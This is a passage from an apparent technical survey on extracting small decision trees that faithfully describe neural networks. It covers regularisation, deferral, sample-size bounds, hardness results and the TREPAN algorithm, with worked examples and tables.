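Part of the decline for ordinary trees may be a search gap, because a standard program built them one split at a time. The number of layers is also only a rough guide to how complicated a network's behaviour is, since the parity network needs just one hidden layer. Still, the experiment suggests that a size budget large enough for a simple network may be too small for a deeper one trained on the same data.

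When a small tree fits badly, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of models that adjust to their context, suggests using a more complex model together with readable summaries of it. Two other options are to keep the tree small and change the network, or to keep the tree small and require it to match the network on only some of the inputs.

### Training a network that a small tree can match

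Many different networks can be about equally accurate on the same task, so a developer can look for one that a small tree describes well. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, do this with "tree regularisation", which adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

minimise (prediction error) + *λΩ*(*W*)

*W* stands for the network's weights. To calculate *Ω*(*W*), a program fits a decision tree to the network's current labels, prunes it, and computes the average number of tests per case. Wu and colleagues prefer this measure to the number of nodes because a tree with long paths for a few unusual cases may still be quick to use on most others.

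Ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on how a slight change in the weights would affect the objective. Fitting a tree doesn't provide this information, so Wu and colleagues train a second, smaller network to predict the average path length from the weights, and they use its smooth predictions as the penalty. They train the second network on weights from recent training and on randomly chosen weights.

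Tree regularisation was tested on artificial data, on speech recordings, and on the records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. On the artificial data, networks with tree regularisation reached an AUC of about 0.9 when their trees needed ten tests per case. Networks with the standard penalties on large weights reached that AUC only when their trees needed more than 25. On the sepsis data, when trees needed two to ten tests, tree regularisation gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than the standard penalties did.

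These AUC figures are for the networks, not for the trees whose path lengths are given. Across twelve prediction tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases, so someone who followed a tree by hand would get a different answer from the network in the other 7% to 19%. The penalty doesn't measure this disagreement. If pruning reduced a tree to a single leaf because no short tree fitted, the penalty would be zero.

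A doctor who treats sepsis examined two of the trees. The tree for predicting who would need a ventilator made sense, because it tested measures of breathing. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital gave a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk to others with organ failure. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign of how missing variables had affected training. But predicting deaths in hospital had the lowest fidelity of the tasks, 81%, so the pattern may have come from the tree rather than the network.

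Schaaf and colleagues found a simpler, two-part penalty, which they call L1-orthogonal regularisation. The first part pushes most weights towards zero, so that each hidden unit depends on few inputs. If a unit depends on only one input, a single split can copy its boundary, whereas a sloping boundary requires a staircase of splits. The second part discourages units from having similar weights, since otherwise many of them might test the same feature. Calculating the penalty requires only the weights, not a fitted tree.

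The setting chosen for each dataset gave the shortest trees while the network still performed as well as one trained without a penalty. Average fidelity rose from 81% to 92% for hospital readmissions, from 89% to 94% for survival on the *Titanic*, and from 86% to 90% for a smaller diabetes dataset. It didn't change for a mushroom dataset and fell from 96% to 95% on an artificial problem with a curved boundary.

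Stronger penalties made the trees both shorter and more faithful:

| Dataset | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* survival | 7.9 tests, 91% | 4.7 tests, 93% | 2.4 tests, 98% |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 14 tests, 98% | 6.4 tests, 99% | 1.4 tests, 100% |
| High incomes | 39 tests, 95% | 16 tests, 98% | 1.7 tests, 100% |
| Hospital readmission | 57 tests, 96% | 16 tests, 98% | 3.9 tests, 100% |

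For a fixed network, a smaller budget can never improve the best fidelity. Fidelity improves here because each column describes different networks, and a strongly penalized network is simple enough for a small tree to match closely. The penalty can also make the network less accurate. One penalized mushroom network had a tree with a single split, which tested whether the mushroom has an odour, but the network's AUC was only 0.88. When a tree matches its network on all the test data, the developer could use the tree instead.

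Wu and colleagues report that tree regularisation took less than twice as long as a standard penalty on the speech data. Schaaf and colleagues found it 30 to 70 times slower than their own method on three small datasets, and could not get it to shorten the trees on the other five. Both results can be true because the tasks and comparison methods differed, but tree regularisation seems harder to use than the first paper suggests.

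If no single small tree fits, a developer can use several. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) divide the inputs into regions that people already find meaningful and train the network to resemble a small tree in each one. This doesn't necessarily shorten the whole description. Two five-node trees, one for applicants with a clean record and one for the rest, match the majority network exactly, but adding the node that separates the two groups brings the total to eleven, as many as in the single exact tree.

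All these methods are for people who train the network themselves. An auditor who has to describe a network that a bank already uses can't replace it with one that is easier to describe.

### Letting the tree defer to the network

A tree can also leave difficult inputs to the network. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) adds a third label, "defer", to the usual "yes" and "no". The network classifies any input that reaches a "defer" leaf. The tree's "coverage" is the share of inputs that it classifies itself.

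Deferring can help a tree match the network that adds income and savings. A seven-node tree can divide the plot into four equal squares by testing whether each number is above one half. The network always approves if both are and always rejects if neither is. The diagonal runs through the other two squares, so the tree defers there. It agrees with the network on every applicant in the half it covers, whereas the best seven-node tree that never defers disagrees on 12.5% of all applicants. For parity, deferring doesn't isolate any easy cases, because a leaf that doesn't defer is right only half the time unless its path tests every input.

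A tree that always defers agrees with the network perfectly but explains nothing, so the user has to limit deferral, either by setting a minimum coverage or by adding a penalty *λ* for each deferred case. With the penalty, a leaf defers if the network's error rate plus *λ* is below the leaf's own error rate. Like a penalty per node, a penalty on deferral can miss the best tree for a given coverage. Schwartz and colleagues construct examples in which this adds almost 25 percentage points of error, but when they converted trees fitted to 13 real datasets, the average loss was less than 0.3 points.

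The simplest method fits an ordinary tree first and then chooses which of its leaves should defer. Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit on how much better a tree designed for deferral could be. Their trees predict true outcomes, but the argument is simpler for trees that predict the network's labels, because the network is then never wrong. Let *d* be the disagreement of the best tree that never defers, and let a tree's loss be its disagreement plus *λ* times the share of cases it defers.

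- Starting from the best ordinary tree, we can defer never or always, so its cost is at most the smaller of *d* and *λ*.
- In any leaf, the more common label is wrong at most half the time. With *λ* no greater than 1/2, deferring in a leaf therefore costs at least 2*λ* times the disagreement it removes, and no tree can cost less than 2*λd*.
- The difference between these two costs is largest when *λ* = *d*, where it equals *d*(1 − 2*d*).

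The possible improvement is at most 12.5 percentage points, which occurs when *d* is 25%. It is 4.5 points when *d* is 5%, and zero for a parity network that no tree in the class can match better than chance. The same limits apply to the extra disagreement at a given coverage if we compare only trade-offs that are optimal for some weighting of disagreement and coverage, or mixtures of those trade-offs. When the trees predict true outcomes, the limits hold only if the network is also about equally accurate everywhere.

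In tests on 15 datasets, three ways of building the trees had average scores within 0.6 percentage points of one another. The models that handled the deferred cases were mostly collections of trees, not neural networks, but the method uses only their labels. The share of cases a tree could decide without reducing accuracy varied widely. For recognising malignant breast tumours, an ordinary tree with deferral decided 88.3% of test cases, and the combined system was 95.9% accurate, the same as the complex model alone. For recognising spam, the complex model was 94.7% accurate. The combined system was 93.6% accurate when the tree decided 30.5% of emails, 90.9% when it decided 53.7%, and 83.0% when it decided 79.8%.

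Schwartz and colleagues also used a tree to identify 200 species of birds in photographs. Neural networks first estimate 112 features that people can recognise, such as the colour of the bill, and the tree tests up to eight of them for each image. It defers on difficult birds to a network that works directly from the image. The combined system was as accurate as an existing one that passes the estimated features to a network with about 60,000 weights, and the tree classified 57% of the images itself. Each path is short, but a tree of depth eight can have 511 nodes. Because the features are estimates, a path can also describe a bird wrongly even when it leads to the right species.

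In this system the tree makes the decisions it covers, so its rules for those cases are exact. An auditor who can't change the bank's network could use the same kind of tree to describe it, with "defer" meaning that the tree gives no description of the network's decision. The rules for applicants the tree doesn't defer could still contain errors, which the auditor would have to measure. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly recommends that explanations in general report the share of cases that simple local models fit acceptably and mark the regions where a global model is unreliable.

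## How many queries it takes to compare the candidates

An auditor estimates a tree's true fidelity from the share of sampled inputs on which the tree and the network agree. When a method compares thousands of trees on a small sample, a mediocre tree can score highest by luck. The fidelity lost this way is the estimation gap, and a standard argument from learning theory gives a sample size that keeps it small.

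### The sample size for a whole class

We begin with one tree, chosen before we draw any inputs. We draw *m* inputs independently from *D*, query the network on each, and record how often the tree agrees. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to fall from its expected value. Here it gives

Pr[measured and true fidelity differ by more than *ε*] ≤ 2 exp(−2*mε*²)

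The same *m* queries can score every tree in the class, because a recorded label can be compared with any tree's answer. The probability that at least one of the |*G*| trees is off by more than *ε* is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|*G*| exp(−2*mε*²). This sum is no more than *δ* if

*m* ≥ ln(2|*G*|/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

To use the formula we have to count the trees. With 100 yes/no features and at most two splits, there are:

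- 2 trees with no split, one for each label
- 100 × 4 = 400 trees with one split, since two leaves can have four combinations of labels
- 100 × 2 × 99 × 8 = 158,400 trees with two splits, since the second split can sit on either branch and test any of the other 99 features, and three leaves can have eight combinations of labels

The class contains 158,802 trees in total. For *ε* = 0.02 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives about 19,600 queries. With 95% confidence, every tree's measured fidelity is then within 2 percentage points of its true fidelity, so the true fidelity of the highest-scoring tree is at most 4 points below that of the most faithful tree.

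Larger trees are far more numerous. A tree with 15 splits can have 9,694,845 shapes, each split can test any of 100 features, and the 16 leaves can have 2¹⁶ combinations of labels. This makes about 6 × 10⁴¹ trees, a slight overestimate because it includes trees that repeat a test along a path. Yet the required sample is only about six times as large as for two splits:

| Class | Number of trees (at most) | Queries for a margin of 2 points |
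|---|---|---|
| One tree fixed in advance | 1 | 4,600 |
| Up to 2 splits (5 nodes) | 158,802 | 19,600 |
| Up to 5 splits (11 nodes) | 3 × 10¹³ | 43,300 |
| Up to 15 splits (31 nodes) | 6 × 10⁴¹ | 125,000 |

The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of trees, so making the class ten times larger adds only about 2,900 queries. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% adds about 4,900 for the two-split class. Halving the margin to 1 point has a much larger effect, quadrupling the sample to about 78,000.

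A numerical feature allows infinitely many thresholds, so we have to restrict them before we can count the trees. Ten thresholds for each of 100 features give 1,000 possible tests and at most 16 million trees with two splits. Comparing these trees takes about 25,300 queries. This estimate is conservative because it adds up the trees' chances of error as if the errors never overlapped, even though many trees differ on only a few inputs and are misjudged together.

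### When some tree matches perfectly

Far fewer queries are enough if the class contains a tree that always agrees with the network. We can then discard any candidate as soon as it disagrees on one sampled input. A tree that disagrees with the network on more than *ε* of all inputs survives *m* queries with probability at most (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, and so the sample needs only

*m* ≥ ln(|*G*|/*δ*) / *ε*

If the two-split class contains a perfect match for the network, 375 queries are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the chosen tree has a fidelity of at least 96%. Otherwise, it takes 19,600 queries to choose a tree whose fidelity is within 4 percentage points of the best tree's.

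In *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) relied on this assumption when they described three models with small decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. One of the models was a neural network that decides on bank loans. They used 365 samples for a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence. Without the assumption, the same class would need about 15,000. Larger samples also slow down the solver that searches for the best diagram. The longest search for the loan network took 388 seconds with 365 samples and 1,299 seconds with 608. Sampling can refute the assumption but not confirm it. If no candidate matches the network on every sampled input, the class contains no perfect match.

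*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption but accepted a margin of 25 points. In one test, its method replaced a tree that scored 91.6% with an equally simple one that scored 91.8%. The test used about 435 samples, so the two scores differed by a single input. A sample with such a wide margin can't show which tree is more faithful.

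### Cheap labels and scarce inputs

Dziugaite and colleagues pointed out that a smaller class can improve accuracy when a program learns from real outcomes. Suppose a hospital has outcomes for 200 patients and 100 yes/no facts about each. Solving the formula for *ε* gives a margin of 20 points for trees with up to two splits and 50 points for trees with up to 15. The larger class may contain a much better tree, but 200 records are too few to guarantee finding it.

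With 125,000 queries to a network, the margins shrink to 0.8 points for the smaller class and 2 points for the larger. The guaranteed limit on the estimation gap is twice the margin, so choosing the smaller class lowers the limit by only 2.4 points. That choice can reduce fidelity by much more. For the network that adds income and savings, the best tree with 31 nodes has a fidelity of 96.9%, and the best with five nodes has 83.3%. In extraction, then, the main effect of a strict size limit is lower fidelity.

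*Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) concludes that pruning, the usual way to stop a tree from fitting noise, is unnecessary when a model supplies the labels. The paper assumes that the model doesn't overfit its data. Its method still lets the user stop growing the tree at a chosen number of nodes to keep the explanation short.

Labels take little computation to obtain, but the formula also requires inputs drawn from *D*. A bank that wants fidelity on its real applicants may have only 2,000 records. For the two-split class, the margin is then 6.3 points, so the selected tree could be up to 12.5 points less faithful than the best one. The bank can generate artificial applicants, but the guarantee then applies to the distribution that produced them.

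### Trees extracted from language models

In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2025), Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues applied such guarantees to four language models of the BERT family, which fill in blanks in sentences. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees with a margin *ε* and a chance of failure *δ*. The researchers removed the first word from sentences such as "She was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" and recorded whether each model preferred "she" or "he". Five periods of birth, nine locations and eight occupations gave 22 yes/no features and 360 possible sentences.

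Their formula assumes that the class contains a perfect match but allows the extracted tree to make up to *k* mistakes on the sample:

*m* ≥ ln(|*G*|(*k* + 1)/(*δεᵏ*)) / *ε* + *k*

With *k* = 0, this is the formula for a perfect match. For *ε* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.1, the sample sizes ranged from 132 sentences (three splits, no mistakes) to 479 (18 splits, 15 mistakes). Trees with 18 splits matched all four models on every sampled sentence, and even the smallest trees disagreed with the models on less than 20% of their samples.

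The trees showed that occupation mattered most to the choice of pronoun. Half of the rules that Ozaki and colleagues counted led from "nurse" to "she", and another 46% led from industrialists, footballers and boxers to "he". These results agree with an earlier study that extracted rules from the same models by a different method.

The guarantee adds little here, because querying all 360 sentences would give every tree's exact fidelity. It would matter for a template with ten blanks and eight options for each, which has over a billion sentences. The formula is also unreliable when *k* is large, because the proof leaves out a factor for the number of ways the mistakes can fall among the sampled inputs. Restoring this factor for 18 splits and 15 mistakes raises the limit on the probability of failure from 10% to over 100%, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. Ozaki and colleagues also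 use a rough count of the trees with *n* splits, *n*²², which gives 31 billion for three splits when there are only about 750,000.

### Drawing inputs for each split

Comparing whole trees on one sample requires searching through all of them, which is often too slow. Most methods instead build a tree one split at a time, which can leave too few sampled inputs for choosing later splits. If 1% of inputs reach a node, a sample of 1,000 provides about ten for choosing the next split.

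*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* solves this with active sampling. At each node, the method draws a fresh set of inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that node, labels them with the model, and uses them to choose the split. Breiman and Shang's 1996 method instead drew inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those that didn't reach the node. To get 1,000 inputs at a node that 1% of inputs reach, it had to draw about 100,000.

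Active sampling avoids this waste by modeling each feature with its own bell-shaped distribution within each cluster of the training data. A path such as "income above 30,000 and age at most 40" then only limits the ranges of two features. The method picks a cluster, favoring clusters whose points often satisfy the path's tests, and then draws each feature from within its allowed range.

The paper proves that as the number of inputs per split grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree the same procedure would build with unlimited data. The proof assumes that the inputs have a continuous, bounded density over a limited range, and that every node has a single best split and every leaf a single best label. The majority network violates the second assumption because savings, a home and a clean record are equally good first splits. The theorem also doesn't specify how many inputs are needed,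 and it applies to a tree built one split at a time, which may not be the best-fitting member of the class.

In experiments on diabetes risk and on balancing a pole on a moving cart, the extracted trees were more faithful at every size than trees from Breiman and Shang's method or from CART, a standard tree-building program. The advantage over CART also held on twelve further combinations of task and model. For the three neural networks that classified patients, the F1 scores against the network's labels were:

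| Dataset | Active sampling | CART |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The researchers also extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 inputs per split, an average of 52% of corresponding nodes had identical tests, against 22% for Breiman and Shang's method. Even with 20,000 inputs, the averages were only 67% and 25%.

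### Getting the same tree twice

A sample can be large enough to find a good tree and still too small to find the same tree each time. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, calculate how many queries it takes for a winner to win again on a new sample. If one tree beats another by a gap *d* in measured fidelity, the chance that a second sample reverses the order is below 5% when

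*m* > 2 × 1.645² × *σ*² / *d*²

Here *σ*² is the variance, across inputs, of the difference between the two trees' scores. The factor of 2 appears because both samples vary.

We can apply this to the "either" and "both" trees for the majority network. They give different labels to half of the applicants, and exactly one of them is right each time, so *σ*² is close to 1/2. The gap depends on how many applicants have a clean record:

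| Share with a clean record | Gap in fidelity | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 265 |
| 51% | 1 point | 27,000 |
| 50.1% | 0.1 points | 2.7 million |

At exactly 50% the trees tie, and no sample is large enough to separate them. In the last row, choosing the wrong tree lowers fidelity by only 0.1 points, but the reader would conclude that the network requires both savings and a home, when the slightly better description is that either is enough.

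To compare a whole class, the method adds up each rival's chance of winning if the comparison were repeated, and requests more queries until the total is low enough. Near-ties can require so many queries that the user has to set a maximum, which makes the result less stable. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) had earlier applied the same idea to each split of a tree in turn in *Approximation Trees*. They found that a stable tree can require very large samples, and warned that the structure of many published trees may depend on which inputs happened to be drawn.

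### What a program gains from the network itself

The methods described so far use the network only to label inputs. Boix-Adserà's theory of distillation gives the program the whole network. The theory counts samples from *D* separately from queries, which the program can make on any input.

If the features are yes/no and the class contains a perfect match, the program needs no samples, because in principle it can compare each tree with the network on every possible input. A tree that always agrees is right under any distribution. For infinite but countable input spaces, ln(1/*δ*)/*ε* samples are enough whenever the class can match the network to any accuracy. For *ε* = 0.04 and *δ* = 0.05, this is 75 samples, however many trees there are. Neither result bounds the computing time, and a direct comparison on 2¹⁰⁰ inputs is infeasible.

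If no tree matches perfectly, the best tree depends on *D*, and knowing the network doesn't reveal *D*. Boix-Adserà shows this with a class in which the inputs come in pairs and every candidate mislabels exactly one input in each pair. The best candidate mislabels the rarer input of every pair. The program has to learn from samples which input that is, so the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of pairs. Sampling for a five-node tree likewise shows which of the unavoidable disagreements are rare.

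Freely chosen queries can still save a lot of work. Suppose a network has 100 yes/no inputs but uses only three. We take two inputs with different labels and change half of the features on which they differ. The new label shows which half contains a feature that matters, and about seven such queries identify one of the three features. Once we have found all three, eight more queries give the network's label for every combination of their values. Learning such a rule from noisy random examples is believed to take on the order of 100³ steps, or 100ᵏ for a rule that uses *k* features.

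Trees are harder to find. Even when a network computes exactly the same function as a small tree, finding that tree by queries alone is NP-hard in general. Boix-Adserà avoids this problem by reading the values of the network's internal units. The method assumes that if the network has in effect learned a tree, then each partial path, such as "has savings and no home", corresponds to a weighted sum of those values. The sum should equal 1 when the conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and its weights must not be too large.

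The algorithm first tries to fit such a sum to each individual condition and keeps the conditions that fit well. It then adds one more condition to each of these, tests the longer combinations in the same way, and continues down to the depth of the tree. The list stays manageable because a network can't represent too many combinations with small weights. Finally, it estimates from samples how often the network outputs "yes" under each surviving combination, and assembles the most faithful tree from them. The running time is polynomial in the size of the tree if all inputs are equally likely. For other distributions, it also grows exponentially with depth.

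Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 features, using five trees of each depth. These were the smallest searches that gave the best results at each depth:

| Depth of tree | Combinations tested | Share of all combinations | Fidelity in the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,141 | 11% | 100% in all |
| 3 | 18,341 | 1.4% | 100% in all |
| 4 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% in all |
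| 5 | 539,362 | 0.02% | 100% in four, 97% in one |

When the algorithm kept fewer combinations, it sometimes lost a path it needed. At depth five, testing only about 7,900 combinations gave fidelities between 69% and 81%. The experiments also cover only networks trained on labels from small trees. A bank's network may not compute any small tree. If so, the theorem gives no guarantee, although the final step can still assemble the best tree from the surviving combinations.

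## Searching for the most faithful tree

Once we have a class of trees, a sample of inputs and the network's labels for them, we can find the highest-scoring tree by computation alone. A computer can try every five-node tree, but this soon takes too long as the trees get larger. Most methods therefore take shortcuts, which lead to a search gap.

### Trying every tree

With 100 yes/no features, 158,802 trees have at most two splits. Scoring them all on 19,600 labelled inputs takes about 3 billion comparisons, which a laptop can finish in a minute or so.

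A shortcut makes this faster still. A tree with two splits uses at most two features, and 100 features form only 4,950 pairs. For each pair, we count how many inputs have each combination of values and how many of those the network approves. Suppose we give the majority network 800 applicants, 100 for each combination of savings, home and payment record:

| Savings | Home | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
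| Yes | Yes | 200 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 100 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| No | No | 0 | 200 |

These counts are enough to calculate the fidelity of any tree that tests only savings and a home, without looking at the individual applicants again. For example, one tree approves applicants who have both and rejects everyone else. It agrees with the network on everyone in the first and last rows and disagrees on 100 applicants in each of the other two rows, so its fidelity is 600/800 = 75%.

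*Theory and applications of agnostic PAC-learning with small decision trees* (Auer, Holte and Maass, 1995) presents T2, an algorithm that learns trees with at most two levels in time almost linear in the number of examples. Given enough examples, it finds a tree nearly as accurate as the best such tree, whatever the input distribution. T2 learns from true labels, but it would work equally well with a network's labels.

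Trying every tree quickly becomes impractical as the budget grows, because each extra split multiplies the number of trees by several hundred. At a billion trees per second, it would take about seven and a half hours to try every tree with up to five splits, and about 2 × 10²⁵ years to try every tree with up to 15.

### Why no fast method is likely to work for every network

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) showed in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that even a method that avoids trying every tree is unlikely to be fast in all cases. They assume that the network computes exactly the same function as some tree with *s* splits, and that the method can both query the network and sample from the input distribution. Even under these assumptions, it is NP-hard to find a tree with at most *s* splits that disagrees with the network on at most a small fixed fraction *ε* of inputs.

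The proof starts from a graph problem called vertex cover. If the graph is a street map in which each street joins two junctions, a vertex cover is a set of junctions that includes at least one end of every street. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, and so is finding one only slightly larger than the smallest, even if no junction has more than a few streets.

Koch and colleagues turn any such map into a function with one yes/no feature for each junction. The function returns "yes" if exactly two features are on and a street joins those two junctions. A tree that computes this function needs a certain number of splits, for two reasons:

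- Follow the path on which every answer is "off". If neither end of some street is tested on this path, the input for that street reaches the same leaf as the input with every feature off. The function gives these two inputs different labels, so the junctions tested on the path must form a cover.
- The input for a street leaves this path at the first of its two junctions. The tree must then test the other junction, because switching it off changes the label. This takes one more split for each street.

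If the smallest cover has *k* junctions and the map has *m* streets, the tree therefore needs at least *k* + *m* splits. We can also build a tree from the cover. It tests the junctions in the cover one by one, tests whether a neighbour is also on, and then checks that all other junctions are off. With *n* junctions in total, the tree has at most *k* + *m* + *mn* splits.

The term *mn* is too large for the size of the tree to reveal the size of the cover. Take a map with 100 junctions and 150 streets, and suppose we want to know whether its smallest cover has 60 junctions or 66. With 60, a tree with at most 15,210 splits exists. With 66, every tree needs at least 216. These ranges overlap, so the size of the tree doesn't settle the question. Koch and colleagues solve this by adding *ℓ* further groups of features, which multiplies *k* + *m* by *ℓ* + 1 but leaves *mn* unchanged. With *ℓ* = 2,500,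 the bounds become:

| Smallest cover | Splits in the smallest tree |
|---|---|
| 60 junctions | At most 2,501 × 210 + 15,000 = 540,210 |
| 66 junctions | At least 2,501 × 216 = 540,216 |

If we could find the smallest tree quickly, we could quickly tell which kind of map we have. We can also answer the method's queries without knowing the smallest cover, because the function depends only on the list of streets.

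This argument covers only trees that match the function on every input. The function returns "no" almost everywhere, so if all inputs were equally likely, a tree with a single leaf would match it on nearly all of them. Koch and colleagues therefore choose an input distribution concentrated on a small set of inputs that force a tree to be large. They also use the fact that covering most of the streets is hard, which rules out small trees that are wrong about a few of the chosen inputs.

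Their result holds even if the method receives a complete description of the function and the input distribution. A method therefore cannot avoid the difficulty just by reading a network's weights, which is why Boix-Adserà's algorithm also needs an assumption about the network's internal values.

### From an exact match to the best fit

Most networks don't match any small tree exactly, so we look for the tree that fits best. This is at least as hard as finding a close fit when an exact match exists. Suppose a fast method always returned a tree with at most *s* splits whose disagreement was within *ε* of the smallest possible. For a function that some tree with *s* splits computes exactly, the smallest possible disagreement is zero, so the method would return a tree that disagrees on at most *ε* of inputs. Koch and colleagues proved that this task is hard.

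Feldman's *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* proves that queries don't make the general best-fit problem easier either. Suppose a method uses queries to find a best fit for every network and every input distribution. We can draw a large sample of labelled inputs and run the method as if those were the only inputs that ever occur. If it queries an input in the sample, we give the recorded label. If it queries any other input, we answer "yes", since labels outside the sample don't affect which tree fits the sample best. The method then returns a tree that fits the sample almost as well as possible, without any real queries. The argument relies on the method working for any network, including one with arbitrary labels outside the sample.

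None of this is an obstacle for a tree with five nodes, two of which are splits. The proof needs trees whose size grows with the number of features. In the example above, the function has 250,100 features and its smallest tree has about 540,000 splits. With a fixed budget of two splits, the number of trees grows only with the square of the number of features. The same is true of covers, since we can find out whether two cameras can watch every street by trying every pair of junctions.

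For larger budgets, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that allowing a tree to be somewhat larger than necessary doesn't make it easier to find in general. Even if some tree with *s* leaves computes the function exactly, finding a good approximation with at most 100*s* leaves, or any other fixed multiple of *s*, is NP-hard. The larger the multiple, the closer the match has to be for the proof to work.

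The proof first establishes hardness for a multiple slightly above 1, then magnifies it by combining *r* separate copies of the function. The combined function returns 1 if an odd number of the copies do. A tree can compute it by handling the copies one after another, so its number of leaves is the *r*th power of the number for one copy. With 70 copies, a 1% difference in the size of one tree therefore becomes a factor of 1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2. The hard part is showing that no tree can do much better than this, even if it makes some errors.

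A much faster algorithm exists if the tree doesn't have to be small. In 1989, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler found a way to learn, in time *n*^O(log *s*), a function that some tree with *s* leaves computes exactly, where *n* is the number of features. But the tree their algorithm returns can also have *n*^O(log *s*) leaves, so it may be far too large to read.

### Faster search when all inputs are equally likely

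The problem becomes much easier if every combination of yes/no answers is equally likely. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a query algorithm for the best-fit problem itself in this case. It returns a tree with at most *s* leaves whose disagreement is at most *ε* above the smallest possible. If *s* is polynomial in *n* and *ε* isn't too small, the running time is *n*^O(log log *n*), which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

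The algorithm uses the influence of each feature, which is the probability that the network's label changes when we replace the feature's value with a random one. An earlier method always split on the most influential feature. For some functions that a tree with *s* leaves can compute, it has to grow a tree with roughly *s*^(log *s*) leaves before it does noticeably better than guessing. Blanc and colleagues instead try several of the most influential features at each split and keep the best resulting tree.

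A few candidate features are enough because some nearly best tree uses only influential ones. If a split in the best tree uses a feature whose influence is at most *τ* among the inputs that reach it, the split can be replaced with whichever of its two subtrees matches the network better. Little is lost because the feature hardly matters for those inputs. Doing this throughout a tree with *s* leaves adds at most *τ* log₂ *s* to the disagreement. If the network exactly matches a tree with *s* leaves, the influences of all its features add up to at most log₂ *s*, so at most (log₂ *s*)/*τ* features can have an influence of *τ* or more. For a tree with 16 leaves and an added disagreement of at most 5 percentage points, *τ* is 0.0125. The algorithm then has at most 320 features to consider at each split, even if the network has a million.

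A network that only roughly matches a small tree may have many more influential features. Blanc and colleagues therefore average the network's labels over small random changes to each input, which again limits the number of candidates.

Queries help in this setting. According to *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025), algorithms that use only statistics from random examples need at least *n*^Ω(log *n*) time to learn trees of polynomial size. *Open Problem* (2022) asks whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on the 2021 algorithm. For a bank, the main limitation is the assumed input distribution, since its applicants are not spread evenly over all combinations of answers.

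### How TREPAN grows a tree

Practical methods have mostly given up the guarantee of a best fit. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN starts with a single leaf and adds splits until it reaches a size limit. It repeats the following steps:

1. Choose the leaf with the most room for improvement.
2. Collect at least 1,000 inputs that reach this leaf. Training examples come first, and TREPAN makes up the rest and queries the network for their labels.
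3. Find the single-feature test that best separates the network's labels among these inputs.
4. Try to improve this test by turning it into one of the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold". TREPAN adds one condition at a time, and each time either keeps *m* the same or raises it by one.
5. Split the leaf, and decide for each new leaf whether it needs further splits.

To choose a leaf, TREPAN calculates

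score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf's label matches the network's. For example, a leaf that receives 40% of inputs and is right about 90% of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. One that receives 10% and is right about 55% scores 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so TREPAN splits it first. The score is the leaf's share of the tree's total disagreement, and so the most that further splits below it could gain. Ordinary tree-building programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN's order matters because the size limit may stop it at any point, and by then it should have dealt with the largest sources of disagreement.

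A leaf needs no further splits if nearly all the inputs that reach it have the same label. In the experiments, TREPAN queried the network until it could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of those inputs had the same label. If every query returns the same label, 59 queries are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with a single layer of up to 40 hidden units, or none, and limited the trees to 15 splits. These are the average results, with the size of the trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data for comparison:

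| Problem | Fidelity | TREPAN splits | TREPAN symbols | C4.5 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional voting | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

A test with *n* conditions counts as *n* symbols, and each C4.5 split counts as one. TREPAN's trees have fewer splits on every problem, but they use fewer symbols only on protein-coding DNA. The trees are well above a five-node budget, since ten splits make 21 nodes.

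The experiments do not show how much of the remaining disagreement, 4.1% to 14.3%, a better search could have removed. On the promoter problem, for example, a much more faithful tree with nine splits may or may not exist. Finding out would require computing the most faithful tree of that size, which was not feasible in 1995.

### Where greedy growth fails

TREPAN is greedy, meaning it makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises earlier choices. This fails when two features matter only in combination.

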